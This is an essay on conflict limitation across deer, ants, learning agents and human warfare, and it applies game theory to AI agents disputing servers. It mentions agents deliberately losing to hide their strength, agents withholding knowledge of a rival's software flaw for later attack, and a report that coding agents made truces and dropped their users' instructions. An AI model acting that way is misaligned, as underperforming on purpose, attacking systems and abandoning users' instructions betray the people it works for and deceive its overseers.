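Some signals are reliable because they are exhausting. A stag in poor condition cannot keep up a long bout of roaring. A challenger has to roar too to test the holder of a harem, so the test tires both stags.

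Other signals are tied to the body by physics. The resonances of a mammal's vocal tract, known as formants, lie closer together when the tract is longer. In a simple tube closed at one end, the spacing is the speed of sound divided by twice the tube's length. *Formant analysis of vertebrate vocalizations* ranks formants among the most reliable acoustic guides to an animal's size.

Deer have evolved a way to stretch that tube. According to *Intrasexual selection drives sensitivity to pitch, formants and duration*, fallow bucks lower the larynx during each groan, which lengthens the vocal tract by 52% on average. In the simple tube, that would bring the formants about a third closer together and make the caller sound much larger. Yet the lowest formants a buck can reach still accurately indicate its size, because a larger buck has more room to lower its larynx. *Roaring High and Low* reports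 the same for Scottish red deer, and playback experiments found that other deer respond to this cue. If every male exaggerates as far as its body allows, listeners can still tell which is larger. A male that stopped exaggerating would sound smaller than it is, so every male has to keep exaggerating.

Early theorists argued that threats revealing only an animal's willingness to fight could not stay honest, because a half-hearted animal could make the same threat as a determined one. Leimar and McNamara describe Enquist's reply that a half-hearted animal making a strong threat may provoke a determined opponent to attack. More motivated birds do tend to use stronger threats, but models do not yet explain the long sequences of different threats that many birds use.

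Bluffing can survive because challenging a possible bluffer is dangerous. Suppose a rival gains 4 by attacking a bluffer but loses 10 through injury by attacking an animal as strong as it seems. Attacking is worthwhile only if more than 10/14, or about 71%, of the animals making the threat are bluffing. Below that share, rivals do better to believe the threat. Mantis shrimps, for example, fight over burrows with a powerful strike, but a newly moulted shrimp is soft and cannot fight. Steger and Caldwell reported in 1983 that such shrimps still threaten intruders, and the threat sometimes works because most shrimps that make it could carry it out.

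### When assessment leads to a raid

Among honeypot ants, measuring strength can also make an attack more likely. In 1976, Bert Hölldobler described the contests of one species, *Myrmecocystus mimicus*, which lives in the deserts of the American Southwest. Hundreds of workers from neighbouring colonies gather on disputed feeding ground. They walk on stiffened legs with their heads and abdomens raised, which makes them look taller. Two opponents circle, stand side by side and drum on each other with their antennae until one gives way. Both then move on to other opponents. Few ants are hurt, and a tournament between evenly matched colonies can go on for days.

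If one colony proves much weaker, the tournament ends quickly and the stronger colony raids the weaker one's nest. The raiders kill or drive off the queen and carry away the brood, young workers and the honeypots, which are workers swollen with stored food. Captured young grow up to work for the raiders' colony.

No ant sees the whole field, so the colonies must combine many small samples. In 1983, Charles Lumsden and Hölldobler proposed several ways they might do this. A worker could count the opponents it meets, or notice how many of them are large, since mature colonies have more large workers. It could also respond to how long it takes to find a free opponent. If 300 ants face 200 and they pair off, 100 ants on the larger side have no opponent, while an ant on the smaller side soon finds another one.

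Assessment protects the weaker side from harm if that side can withdraw and the winner has nothing more to gain by attacking. A beaten stag, for example, can walk away, and the winner usually gains little by chasing it. If either condition fails, the stronger side can use assessment to learn when an attack is safe. A weak ant colony is exposed in this way because it cannot leave without losing its nest, young and food to the stronger colony.

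### Trials of strength between AI agents

Two AI agents that want the same server could decide who gets it with a trial of strength. They might attack and defend isolated copies of the server, with the loser conceding the real one. They could also simulate an unrestrained fight and divide the server according to the result. Simulated rounds hurt nobody, so the agents could run far more of them than stags or fish can fight.

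A modest number of runs may be enough. In the earlier territory example, A's chance of winning a war was 0.6, and both sides preferred peace if A's share was between 0.48 and 0.68. If they simulated the war about 150 times and gave A a share equal to the fraction of wars it won, that share would be within 0.08 of the true value roughly 95% of the time, so the division would nearly always leave both sides better off than fighting. The more destructive a real war would be, the less precise the simulation has to be. However, more runs would not correct an error that the simulation repeats every time.

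The rivals would also have to trust the simulation's inputs. Suppose one agent in ten is strong, every strong agent can pass a small demonstration, and 30% of weak agents can fake a pass. Out of 100 agents, 10 strong ones and 27 weak ones pass, so an agent that passes has only a 27% chance of being strong, up from 10%. Repeating the demonstration adds nothing if the same weak agents can fake it every time. A more useful test, like the deer's roar, would require something a weak agent cannot do, such as breaking into a test system that its rival chose. An agent might also hide its strength by losing on purpose, which is harder to detect because any strong agent can do it.

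If agents could prove their strength safely, they would find it hard to keep it secret. The strongest agents would reveal their strength to get better terms. The strongest of those still silent would then do the same to avoid being taken for average, and so on until silence indicated weakness. This process can stop if proving strength reveals something a rival could use. For example, an agent that plans to win through an undiscovered flaw in its rival's software cannot demonstrate the flaw without helping the rival fix it.

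Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and fighting would destroy a tenth of it. A is sure to win unless B knows of a flaw in A's systems, in which case each has an even chance. If B knows of a flaw and they fight, each can expect 0.45. A simulation that included the flaw would give each 0.5, so both should prefer it. But if B proposes a simulation and A has time to search its systems first, A can find and fix the flaw and leave B with nothing, so B does better to attack at once.

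Running the simulation right away solves only part of the problem. A has seen the flaw and can repair it, which reduces its payoff by, say, 0.05. It could then fight and expect 0.85, much more than the 0.5 it accepted. A contest of strength normally gives the loser a reason to concede, but this one gives A a reason to break the agreement, because A can use what it learned to change who would win the real fight.

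A trusted third party could examine both agents in private and announce only the odds. This would protect the details of the flaw, but A expected to win for certain, so it would learn from the odds that it had a weakness and could start looking for it. Under Clifton's proposal, an agent reveals its secrets only after the other side has committed to a bargain, which avoids this problem if the commitment is binding. Without such a commitment, a weak agent also faces the honeypot ants' problem, because a rival that sees proof of its weakness may realize it can safely take more than the disputed server.

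An agent's fighting ability also depends on where it fights. An agent with administrator rights may beat a more capable one that lacks them, and the result could reverse if the two exchanged permissions, tools or computing power. If each of three agents has an attack that works against only one of the others, A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A, so no single measure of strength would predict every fight. A test therefore has to reproduce the conditions of the real dispute. Some of the coding agents in Anthropic's experiments ended a fight with a performance tournament, but a tournament predicts who would win a fight only if the same abilities decide both.

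Even an accurate result may not last. Stags lose condition over weeks, so they need signals that change as their condition does. An AI agent can gain a new model, more copies or wider access within minutes, and an agent that does this after losing has less reason to keep respecting the result.

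## Ownership, rank and other rules that settle disputes without a fight

Rivals can also settle a dispute without measuring strength, by using some other fact. For example, a territory might go to whoever reached it first, with latecomers leaving at once. Such a rule is a convention. Each party follows it because it expects the others to, although a different rule could have worked too.

Maynard Smith and Parker added the ownership rule to the Hawk–Dove game as a strategy called Bourgeois, in which an animal fights if it is the owner and yields if it is the intruder. In this example, the prize again adds 4 to an animal's score, an injury subtracts 10, and every animal is the owner in half of its contests. The table shows each strategy's score against a Bourgeois opponent.

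| | As owner | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bourgeois** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Hawk** (always fights) | 4 | −3 | 0.5 |
| **Dove** (always yields) | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Neither Hawks nor Doves can spread in a Bourgeois population, and nobody in it gets hurt. Bourgeois can also replace the mixture of 40% Hawks and 60% Doves. All three strategies earn 1.2 against that mixture, but against Bourgeois, Bourgeois earns 2 and the mixture earns only 0.8.

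This calculation does not depend on what ownership means. If intruders always fought and owners always yielded, everyone would again average 2. When followers of the two opposite rules meet, both fight in half of their contests and both yield in the other half, so each side averages −0.5. Neither rule can therefore spread when the other is already common.

An intruder should still ignore the rule if it is strong enough or needs the prize enough. If it would win a fight against a determined owner with probability w, its expected payoff from fighting is 14w − 10, which is positive when w is above 71%. An evenly matched intruder should ignore the rule if the prize is worth more than 10 to it. Maynard Smith and Parker could not give a real example of a difference between rivals that affected neither strength nor the value of the prize, and they doubted that one existed. They wanted to show only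 that such a difference could settle a contest.

### Signals that both sides can read

The general form of such a rule is a correlated equilibrium, an idea introduced by the game theorist Robert Aumann. Each player receives a signal, and following it is the player's best choice given what it implies about the others. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) gives the example of two cars approaching a crossing. Each driver wants to go, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. A traffic light shows one driver green and the other red, and neither gains by disobeying if the other obeys.

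A coin toss could do the same for two animals. Suppose the rule is that A fights and B yields on heads, and the reverse on tails. The animal assigned to yield gets 0 if it follows the rule and −3 if it fights. The animal assigned to fight gets 4 if it follows the rule and 2 if it displays. Both do better by following the rule, so they follow it, and each averages 2 over many tosses. Ownership assigns the two roles in the same way, without a toss.

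An arbitrary rule can enforce itself only if the loser prefers getting nothing to fighting. In the Hawk–Dove game the loser does, because fighting a determined opponent is worth −3. In the earlier territory example, either side could expect at least 0.32 from war, so the loser of a draw, which still has its army, would rather fight than accept nothing. Drawing lots therefore cannot settle that dispute.

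The signals need not always be opposite. If each rival sees only its own, both may sometimes be told to yield, which is useful in games where the two do best when both hold back. With the same payoffs, an animal told to yield should obey if there is at least a 40% chance that its rival was told to fight. Puelma Touzel derives a more general condition for Chicken. The more a player gains by exploiting a rival that yields, the less often both can be told to yield.

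Rivals can still end up fighting if they disagree about the fact that is supposed to settle the dispute. If both believe they are the owner in a share e of their disputes, the average payoff falls from 2 to 2 − 5e. The rule still does better than the Hawk–Dove mixture as long as e is below 16%. Two AI agents could give a server to whichever of them has the earlier timestamp, but they would need to agree on which clock to trust and what counts as a claim.

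### Why owners usually win

The first field test of the ownership rule seemed to confirm it. Male speckled wood butterflies perch in patches of sunlight on the forest floor and watch for females. In an experiment published in 1978, N. B. Davies netted the owner of a patch, waited until another male arrived, and then released the original owner. The new owner won every time, after a brief contest in the air.

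Leimar and McNamara describe later work on the species that did not support this result. When an owner left its sunspot for a while and another male moved in, the first male usually won it back. In a large outdoor cage, males that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer in contests over it, so they seemed to be responding to the territory's value.

Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners in most species win mainly because they are better fighters or value the prize more. Strong animals are more likely to become owners. Maynard Smith and Parker had also pointed out that an owner may have explored its territory, settled its boundaries and built a nest, all of which it would lose by leaving.

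*From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell, 2006) defends the convention of respecting ownership. Earlier models fixed the value of a territory and the harm from fighting in advance, but in this paper's model both depend on how the whole population behaves. If animals without territories often attack owners, more of these animals die, and the survivors can more easily wait for a vacancy. Intruders therefore have a reason to hold back that owners do not have.

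Kokko and colleagues ran the model with 1,000 random combinations of death rates, fighting risks and search speeds, each time starting from a population with no respect for ownership. Full or partial respect evolved in 592 cases, and fighting continued at every meeting in 398. Owners came to give way to intruders in only 10 cases, in which owners died on average 44 times as fast as animals without territories. The counts depend on the ranges chosen for the model, so they do not measure how common respect is in nature, but they help explain why a rule that owners give way is so rare. The researchers knew of only two reported cases of such a rule, in a social spider and a captive fish.

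None of those 1,000 runs included differences in strength, so respect for ownership could arise without them. Such differences did reinforce it. In a separate comparison, intruders challenged owners in about 40% of encounters when all animals fought equally well, and in about 23% when the stronger animal always won. In the second case, 94% of owners were strong, compared with 48% of the animals without territories.

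The field evidence is hard to interpret because a convention that works leaves few fights to record. Kokko and colleagues cite a study of cichlid fish that left out the 95% of encounters in which the intruder retreated without a fight. By contrast, in controlled experiments on speckled wood butterflies that Kemp and Wiklund reported in 2004, the males always began to fight at once, and the more aggressive ones tended to end up as owners. Kokko and colleagues interpret this to mean that the species does not respect ownership and that owners win because they are better at fighting.

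### Rank among animals and learning agents

Animals that live in groups meet the same rivals repeatedly, so they can let past results decide new disputes. In a dominance hierarchy, one member of each pair regularly wins and the other yields. The animals may fight while establishing their ranks, but they can settle later disputes without fighting. Rank may reflect strength, but it can also magnify luck, because in many species winning a contest makes an animal more likely to win its next one, even against a stranger, and losing makes it more likely to lose again.

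Hierarchies can form even among equally strong agents, as Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) showed in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained 300 separate populations of six agents to play Chicken in random pairs. An agent that played hawk against a dove gained 5, and the dove lost 2. Two doves got nothing, and two hawks lost 10 each. Each agent had its own neural network and could see only a number identifying its opponent. A standard learning algorithm adjusted the networks to earn higher rewards, and nothing in the rewards referred to rank.

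The agents learned to play hawk against some opponents and dove against others. Rachum and colleagues counted one agent as dominant over another if it played hawk at least 55 percentage points more often than the other did. The 300 populations settled into 248 distinct hierarchies, and the most common ones appeared in only three populations each. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C, and C dominating A.

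Six agents form 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 possible patterns of dominance. Only 720 of them, about 2%, rank all six agents from top to bottom, yet 231 of the 248 hierarchies did so. The agents seem to have had no preference among these 720 rankings. If each population had picked one at random, 300 populations would have produced about 245 different rankings. Which agent ended up on top was arbitrary, but each population kept firmly to its own ranking.

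In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the opponent's identifying number with a random one in a share of games that ranged from none to all. The less reliably agents could identify their opponents, the less their behavior within each pair diverged. An agent that can discard its identity could therefore escape a low rank.

Learning agents that do not recognise each other can still divide into roles. In *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents played the Hawk–Dove game in random pairs and kept no record of whom they met. The population split into one group that tended to play Hawk and another that tended to play Dove. This split prevents fewer fights than a hierarchy does, because two agents from the Hawk group will sometimes meet.

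Rachum and colleagues also tested whether a hierarchy could outlast its members. They put some trained agents in a new population with untrained ones, then trained the newcomers there. When two experienced agents were grouped with four newcomers, the newcomers reproduced the old ranking among themselves with a median fidelity of 80%, compared with the 50% expected by chance, since each relationship can go only two ways.

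The experienced agents passed on the order by enforcing it. They kept playing hawk against any agent that had taken a lower place, so a newcomer in that place lost 10 whenever it fought back. It is less obvious how the newcomers learned their ranks relative to each other, since the experienced agents took no part in games between newcomers. Perhaps a newcomer that had learned to yield to the experienced agents kept yielding when it played other newcomers, much as animals do after a defeat.

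The hierarchies also resembled those of hens and mice. In both the simulated populations and the mice, for example, cycles were least common at the top and bottom ranks. The resemblance is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the researchers chose the learning rate that gave the closest match to the mice. Preliminary runs with faster learning produced less stable hierarchies, in which agents held one rank for a time and then moved to another.

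As of May 2026, Rachum's online list of papers included no later work on dominance. Some later research by others assigns ranks to language models instead of letting ranks emerge. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had two copies of GPT-4.1-nano rate film reviews and then revise their ratings after seeing each other's. When the prompt called one a senior expert and the other a junior trainee, the junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%. Ability mattered more than titles when the models differed. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred in 78% of trials whatever its title, and when it had the senior title, both models deferred about equally often. Deferring on a film review had no consequences for the models, so it remains unclear whether a title would make a model defer when it had something to lose.

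### Conventions among language models

Groups of language models can settle on a shared rule without anyone choosing it for them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from groups of 24. In each game, both agents picked one of ten letters as a name. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. The agents remembered only their last five games, and the prompt did not tell them they belonged to a group.

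Every group came to use a single name, including groups of up to 200 agents. The choice was not entirely arbitrary, because some names won far more often than others, even with models that showed no preference in their first game. In a version with two names, an agent that had matched its partner nearly always repeated the name, and one that had failed nearly always switched. By the third game, agents responded differently to equivalent histories depending on which name had succeeded or failed. These small differences grew until the whole group favored one name.

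Flint Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn settled conventions by adding agents that always used the other name. The share needed to convert the group ranged from 2%, or about one agent in a group of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the name. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents abandoned the less favored name without any outside pressure.

A developer might exploit this in a system where agents have a rule for sharing servers, by adding a few agents that never yield. But the naming game gives little idea of how many stubborn agents it would take to overturn such a rule, because an agent loses nothing by switching names once the others have switched, whereas some agents lose out under a rule about servers.

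*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes three tests for whether a pattern of this sort counts as a norm. The group's behavior must converge, the agents' ability to reward or punish each other must maintain that behavior or have maintained it in the past, and similar groups must be able to settle on different patterns. The naming game passes all three, but it passes the last only weakly because of the bias toward certain names. Anagnou and Salge mainly object that the experimenters supplied the stakes by telling agents to maximize their points. The experiment shows that models can keep to a convention when matching earns points, but not which conventions they would form when working for real users.

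A larger group can make the outcome less arbitrary. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can amplify a model's preference, create a new one or reverse it, depending on the number of agents. Anagnou and Salge report that, above a certain size, every group that reaches agreement settles on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words. In large groups, simulated agents stood in for the models. If rules about who yields work the same way, a small trial may not show which rule a large system will adopt.

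Groups can also fail to agree on one rule. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran 432 naming games on networks of 16 agents, in which each agent could play with only three others. More competing names survived in networks with tight clusters or central connecting points than in more evenly connected ones. With a longer memory, agents in the clustered networks settled sooner, but without agreeing on one name. Local differences may do little harm until agents from different clusters meet. Those meetings could then go badly, since with the Hawk–Dove numbers, followers of opposite ownership rules average −0.5 against each other.

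Language models can often agree on who should yield without discussing it. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, simulated robots that each had to reach a different goal on a grid. When two or more wanted the same goal, each robot queried its own copy of a language model about which of them should have it. Each copy was told how far every robot would have to travel if it won or yielded, and that the other copies were identical models. Across seven models and 8,511 conflicts, all the robots chose the same winner at the first attempt in 60.6% to 99.0% of conflicts, depending on the model.

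With every model, the team finished sooner on average than under a fixed rule that gave the goal to the robot with the lowest number. However, the robots shared a single score, so the one that yielded lost nothing. Agents with rival users would each have a reason to name themselves as the winner or exaggerate how much they needed the prize. A fixed-number rule allocates the prize less efficiently, but agents can't influence it with such claims.

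### Stable rules with permanent losers

A stable hierarchy can still treat some of its members badly. The rewards in Rachum and colleagues' game show what each rank receives in a linear hierarchy if everyone respects it.

| Rank | Agents it dominates | Average payoff per game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 6 | 0 | −2.0 |

If the agents had no ranks and all played hawk with the same stable probability, each would average about −0.77. The hierarchy therefore makes five of the six better off and the lowest one worse off. The lowest agent still obeys, because it would lose 10 instead of 2 if it fought back.

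A coin toss before each game would prevent as many fights as the hierarchy and give every agent an average of 1.5. It would be equally stable, since the loser of the toss would rather lose 2 than 10. But the top three agents earn more than 1.5 under the hierarchy, so they have no reason to switch, and the others cannot introduce the coin toss by themselves.

The lowest-ranked agent might do better by rebelling. It loses an extra 8 each game it fights back, but once an opponent learns to yield, the agent gains 7 more per game than before. Rebelling is worthwhile if the agent expects many more games and its opponents learn quickly. Rachum and colleagues' agents did not plan ahead in this way, but a more capable agent could, and its opponent would also lose 10 in every failed attempt.

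In a model by Kokko and colleagues, animals with no territory fight at every meeting if they die young and rarely find a place to breed. Kokko and colleagues call these animals desperadoes. An AI agent that always loses disputes over the computing power it needs is in the same position. A rule that gives every agent a reasonable chance of winning is fairer and may therefore also last longer.

Unequal power can also undermine cooperation. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes simulations in which four language-model agents drew on a common resource for twelve rounds. The cooperation that models showed as equals did not carry over to groups in which some agents moved earlier or had greater rights to take from the resource. The agents could not communicate, punish one another or form coalitions, so the weaker ones had few ways to respond.

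In practice, the ownership rule will favor faster agents and give every agent a reason to race. It looks fair in the Hawk–Dove game because everyone is the owner half the time. Anagnou and Salge describe such a race among trading firms, where the first to react to a price change takes the profit. One new cable cut the round trip for data between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon made it obsolete by cutting the time to 8.5. AI agents under a first-come rule could likewise claim servers before they need them, and the users with the slowest agents would lose nearly every time.

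## Limits on weapons, targets and times in human warfare

Groups that go to war have usually failed to agree on a rule, such as ownership or rank, for deciding who gets a prize. Many have still limited which weapons they use, whom they attack and when they fight. These limits are harder for a group to keep than for two wrestling snakes, because a single soldier can break them.

### Arranged battles in New Guinea

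The Maring live in the mountains of New Guinea and fought traditional wars until the Australian government largely stopped them in the 1950s. Rappaport's *Ritual Regulation of Environmental Relations Among a New Guinea People* (1967) draws on fourteen months with the Tsembaga, one of about twenty Maring groups. The Tsembaga had 204 members in 1963, and the largest Maring group had about 900.

The anthropologist Andrew Vayda reconstructed the course of Maring wars from people's accounts. Two groups first met on an agreed fighting ground and shot arrows from behind large shields, often for days and with few deaths. If they did not make peace, they could move on to axes and thrusting spears. In the last stage, one side burned the other's houses and killed men, women and children. Vayda suggested that the early fights let each side see how many allies the other could bring, much as roaring lets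 stags judge each other.

The Maring also limited when they could fight. A group that had not been driven off its land planted a ritual shrub and kept a truce until it had raised enough pigs to repay its ancestors and allies with a great sacrifice. People told Rappaport that raising the pigs took as little as five years in a good place and ten or more in a bad one.

Anthropologists could watch the Dani fight because their wars were still going on in 1961. *Dead Birds*, a film made that year, shows hundreds of men facing each other across open ground. They fought around midday on what the Peabody Museum's *Michael Rockefeller* calls designated battlegrounds, and stopped when it rained. Dani archers did not shoot in volleys, and they did not put feathers on their arrows, though feathers would have made the arrows more accurate. Raiders did not attack at night. *The History of the Culture of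 War* quotes a later account by the anthropologist Karl Heider, who did not think that Dani leaders had ever met to agree on these limits.

Heider's team watched one front for five and a half months. They counted nine battles, two of which barely started, and nobody died in any of them. Nine raids in the same period killed six men and boys. A raiding party of about a dozen men would cross the no-man's-land unseen and look for someone alone in a garden or fetching water.

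On 4 June 1966, part of the alliance that Heider had studied attacked its own allies at dawn. The attackers killed about 125 people in an hour, including women and children, and burned many homes. At the 1961 rate, raids on that front would have taken nine or ten years to kill as many. The limits on battles did not protect the victims, because the attackers were settling old grievances with allies, not fighting an arranged battle with the usual enemy.

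In *The Dugum Dani*, Heider (1970) wrote that his first picture of Dani war had been "not so much wrong as only half right". The 1966 attack had a precedent in about 1950, when a quarrel within the same alliance ended in a fight that killed many of one group and drove the survivors from their land. Heider concluded that years of restrained fighting alternated with short outbursts that rearranged the alliances.

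### Was "ritual war" mild?

The archaeologist Lawrence Keeley collected death rates to challenge the idea that war in small societies did little harm. Our World in Data's *Data review* (2013) lists his figures, including 480 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year for the Dugum Dani of New Guinea in 1961 and 320 for the Mae Enga, also of New Guinea, between 1900 and 1950. His rate for Germany from 1900 to 1990, which covers both world wars, is 160.

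At a rate of 480, war would kill 24 people a year in an alliance of 5,000. Rates in the same collection range from 20 in the Andaman Islands to 1,450 among the Kato of California. Such estimates are rough because a few deaths can greatly change a small group's rate, and wars may be studied more in societies known for fighting. But other evidence also suggests that Dani war was deadly. Heider estimated from family histories that war caused 28.5% of deaths among men and 2.4% among women, according to the University of Houston's *Dead Birds*.

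Dani wars were deadly even though the battles could be mild, because the strictest limits applied only to the battles. The wars also rarely stopped. A limit that makes each fight less deadly may save few lives if the fighting goes on for years or the killing moves to raids that the limit does not cover.

Darmangeat (2026), in *The war of concepts*, objects to ritual war as a category. "Ritual" can mean that people fight for a god or merely that they follow a set form, and every war involves some ritual, such as saluting and raising flags. He would instead classify individual fights by whether they are meant to restore peace and whether both sides have agreed to them beforehand. For him, an agreed fight must also specify what counts as victory, so avoiding certain weapons is not enough.

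Agreed fights vary in how deadly they are. In the "great fights" of the Mae Enga, the two sides fought for weeks under strict rules, and each usually lost no more than a handful of men. The side with fewer deaths won, and feasts and large exchanges of goods followed. In Arnhem Land in northern Australia, clans could agree to end a quarrel with a single battle called a *ganygarr*. This battle also followed a recognised form, but it did not limit the killing, and the clans used every means they had, including trickery.

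Darmangeat's distinction is useful because it separates two of the things a limited conflict needs, limits on weapons and a way to decide who has won. The Dani limited their weapons for years but had no way to decide a winner, so their wars had no natural end. Fights between champions, by contrast, have usually had a rule for naming the winner.

### The rules of hoplite battle

Hoplites were the armoured infantry of the Greek city-states, who fought in close formation with spears and large shields. In *The Rules of War in Classical Greece*, Josiah Ober (1996) listed a dozen unwritten rules that he thought governed hoplite warfare between about 700 and 450 BC. Under these rules, cities declared war before fighting, observed sacred truces and spared heralds. They fought in summer, after a challenge, and made little use of archers and other light troops. The winners put up a trophy and did not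 pursue the losers far, and the losers conceded defeat by asking for their dead.

If Ober is right, hoplite battle limited how cities fought, tested them against each other and gave the loser a way to concede. He argued that the system depended on cities being willing to fight in the open. When Sparta invaded in 431 BC, Athens kept its people behind the city walls and relied on its fleet. Sparta could no longer settle the war by winning a battle on Athenian farmland, and over the following decades both sides massacred people who had surrendered.

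Peter Krentz (2002) replied in *Fighting by the Rules* that much of this code was a later invention. The protection of heralds and holy places was old, but it was part of Greek religion in general. The evidence for most of the rules about battle dates from after the Persian invasion of 480 BC, often from writers who contrasted their own time with a nobler past. Strabo, for example, mentions an ancient agreement between two cities to ban long-range missiles, but he wrote about seven centuries after their war. Early Greeks also used ambushes and deception.

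Krentz's argument about the dates is stronger, since Ober's rules would have had to operate for two centuries while leaving little trace in sources from the time. The battles also killed many men. In an earlier study, Krentz estimated that the winning side lost about 5% of its men on average and the losing side about 14%. At those rates, two armies of 5,000 would together lose about 950 men in one battle.

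### Truces in the trenches

In quiet parts of the Western Front during the First World War, British and German soldiers often stopped trying to kill each other. They left ration parties alone and shelled the same empty places at the same times each day. Tony Ashworth used diaries, letters and unit records to study this system, which soldiers called "live and let live", in *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980). He estimated that it operated during about a third of British divisions' tours in the trenches.

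In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Robert Axelrod (1984) attributed the truces to the static front. The same small units faced each other for weeks, so each could punish the other for an attack. Soldiers reminded the enemy of this by demonstrating their accuracy. German snipers, for instance, fired at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it. A unit leaving the line would tell its replacements about the arrangement.

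The generals wanted real fighting, but soldiers could obey ordinary orders to fire by shooting to miss. Raids on enemy trenches were harder to fake because commanders could check whether a raiding party had brought back prisoners or left bodies behind. The raids also provoked revenge at unpredictable times, and Axelrod credits them with destroying the live-and-let-live system.

The statistician Andrew Gelman has objected that the soldiers may not have faced much of a dilemma. A man who fired drew fire in return, so holding back could be the safest choice even without any threat of later punishment. In that case reciprocity explains less of the soldiers' restraint than Axelrod thought, but his account of the collapse still holds, because the soldiers and their superiors wanted different things. A truce between AI agents could set the agents against their principals in the same way, as it did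 when Anthropic's coding agents conceded and dropped their users' instructions.

### The ban on gunfire between India and China

India and China have never agreed where their Himalayan border lies. A 1996 agreement forbids both sides from opening fire or using explosives within two kilometres of the Line of Actual Control, which separates the areas they hold. Soldiers on patrol still carried guns but settled their confrontations by shouting, shoving and sometimes throwing stones.

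On the night of 15 June 2020, Indian and Chinese troops in the Galwan valley fought for hours with stones, iron rods and clubs studded with nails. Twenty Indian soldiers died. China acknowledged four deaths the following February, but other estimates are higher. India's foreign minister said that the Indian troops carried firearms but did not use them, in keeping with long practice under the border agreements.

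The limit weakened afterwards but did not disappear. India allowed its commanders to use firearms in exceptional circumstances. By early September soldiers near Pangong lake had fired warning shots, reportedly the first shots on the line in 45 years, and each government blamed the other. But when troops clashed further east in December 2022, they again fought hand to hand. In October 2024 the two governments agreed on new patrol arrangements.

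The ban probably reduced the danger that a brawl would become a battle, although the two nuclear powers had other reasons to avoid one. It did not resolve the dispute, and the brawls still became deadly as soldiers escalated as far as they could with the weapons it allowed.

### Lines that both sides can see

Rivals who can barely communicate need limits that each can expect the other to recognise. Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, used poison gas as an example. Enemies can arrive at "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would require them to settle how much, where and in what circumstances. In the Korean War, the Chinese border and the line between conventional and nuclear weapons served as similar limits.

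A limit of degree is also hard to police. Suppose two armies agree to fire no more than ten shells a day, and each side's count of the other's shells is off by about three in either direction. If one side fires exactly ten, the other will count more than ten on nearly half of all days and suspect a breach. The side counting could ignore any count below sixteen, but its rival could then safely fire several extra shells. If the limit were zero, a single explosion would show that someone had broken it.

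The best place to draw the line depends on what the fighters can control. Maynard Smith and Price pointed out that cattle would find it hard to fight gently because they have dangerous horns and charge clumsily. Cattle instead draw the line at physical contact and often threaten each other from a distance. Cats also have deadly weapons, but they do wrestle and scratch. Maynard Smith and Price guessed that cats recognise many levels of fighting and test each other in small steps, so one breach does not take them straight to the most dangerous level.

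A rule that AI agents must never delete each other's files would likewise be easier to check than a rule against excessive force. But it would have the same weakness as the ban on gunfire, because an agent could obey it and still ruin a rival's work by filling the disk or using up the memory. So a rule has to cover the main ways of doing harm as well as be clear.

### Retaliation and its errors

Axelrod's model shows when the threat of retaliation is enough to sustain a truce. Each side gets 3 points for a quiet day and 1 for a day on which both fire. If only one side fires, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose a single attack ends the truce for good and the two units have a 90% chance of still facing each other the next day. Keeping the truce is then worth 30 points in total, and breaking it is worth 14. If the chance is only 30%, keeping the truce is worth about 4.3 points and breaking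 it about 5.4. Keeping the truce is at least as good as breaking it when the chance is 50% or higher.

The largest body of evidence on retaliation between states is in Morrow's *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009). He divided twentieth-century wars between states into pairs of enemies and rated how each side treated the other in nine areas, such as prisoners, civilians and chemical weapons. The table shows the results for the 947 cases in which he had evidence.

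| Conduct | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No reported violations | 385 | 41% |
| Only minor or infrequent violations | 306 | 32% |
| Frequent major violations | 195 | 21% |
| Major violations so frequent that the rule meant little | 61 | 6% |

Enemies tended to behave alike. In 1,066 ratings, which count each pair of enemies twice, once from each side, the two sides had the same level of compliance in 580 and were more than one level apart in only 76. Morrow found evidence of reciprocity even after he adjusted for other factors, including the intensity of the war, which could make both sides behave badly without either copying the other. However, enemies did not answer each violation with an equal one.

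Treaties mattered mainly because they strengthened each side's response to the other's conduct. In a simple comparison, states that had ratified a treaty behaved much like states that had not. But when both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty, each reacted between 28% and 162% more strongly to the other's conduct than when only one or neither had, and full compliance was somewhat more common. Morrow explains this by arguing that each side learns from public ratification what the other has accepted and what it will treat as a breach.

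Compliance depended at least as much on the kind of act a rule covered. States complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with those on civilians. Morrow attributes this to the number of people who can break each rule. Soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders supply it, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a civilian or a man trying to surrender. The other side may then be unable to tell a crime by one soldier from a change of policy.

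Suppose each of 500 soldiers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a rule in a given week. The chance that at least one breaks it is about 39%, compared with 0.1% if only one commander could break it. A company running 500 AI agents would have the same problem if any of them could attack a rival's system. Its rivals would need a way to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack, or they would retaliate against accidents.

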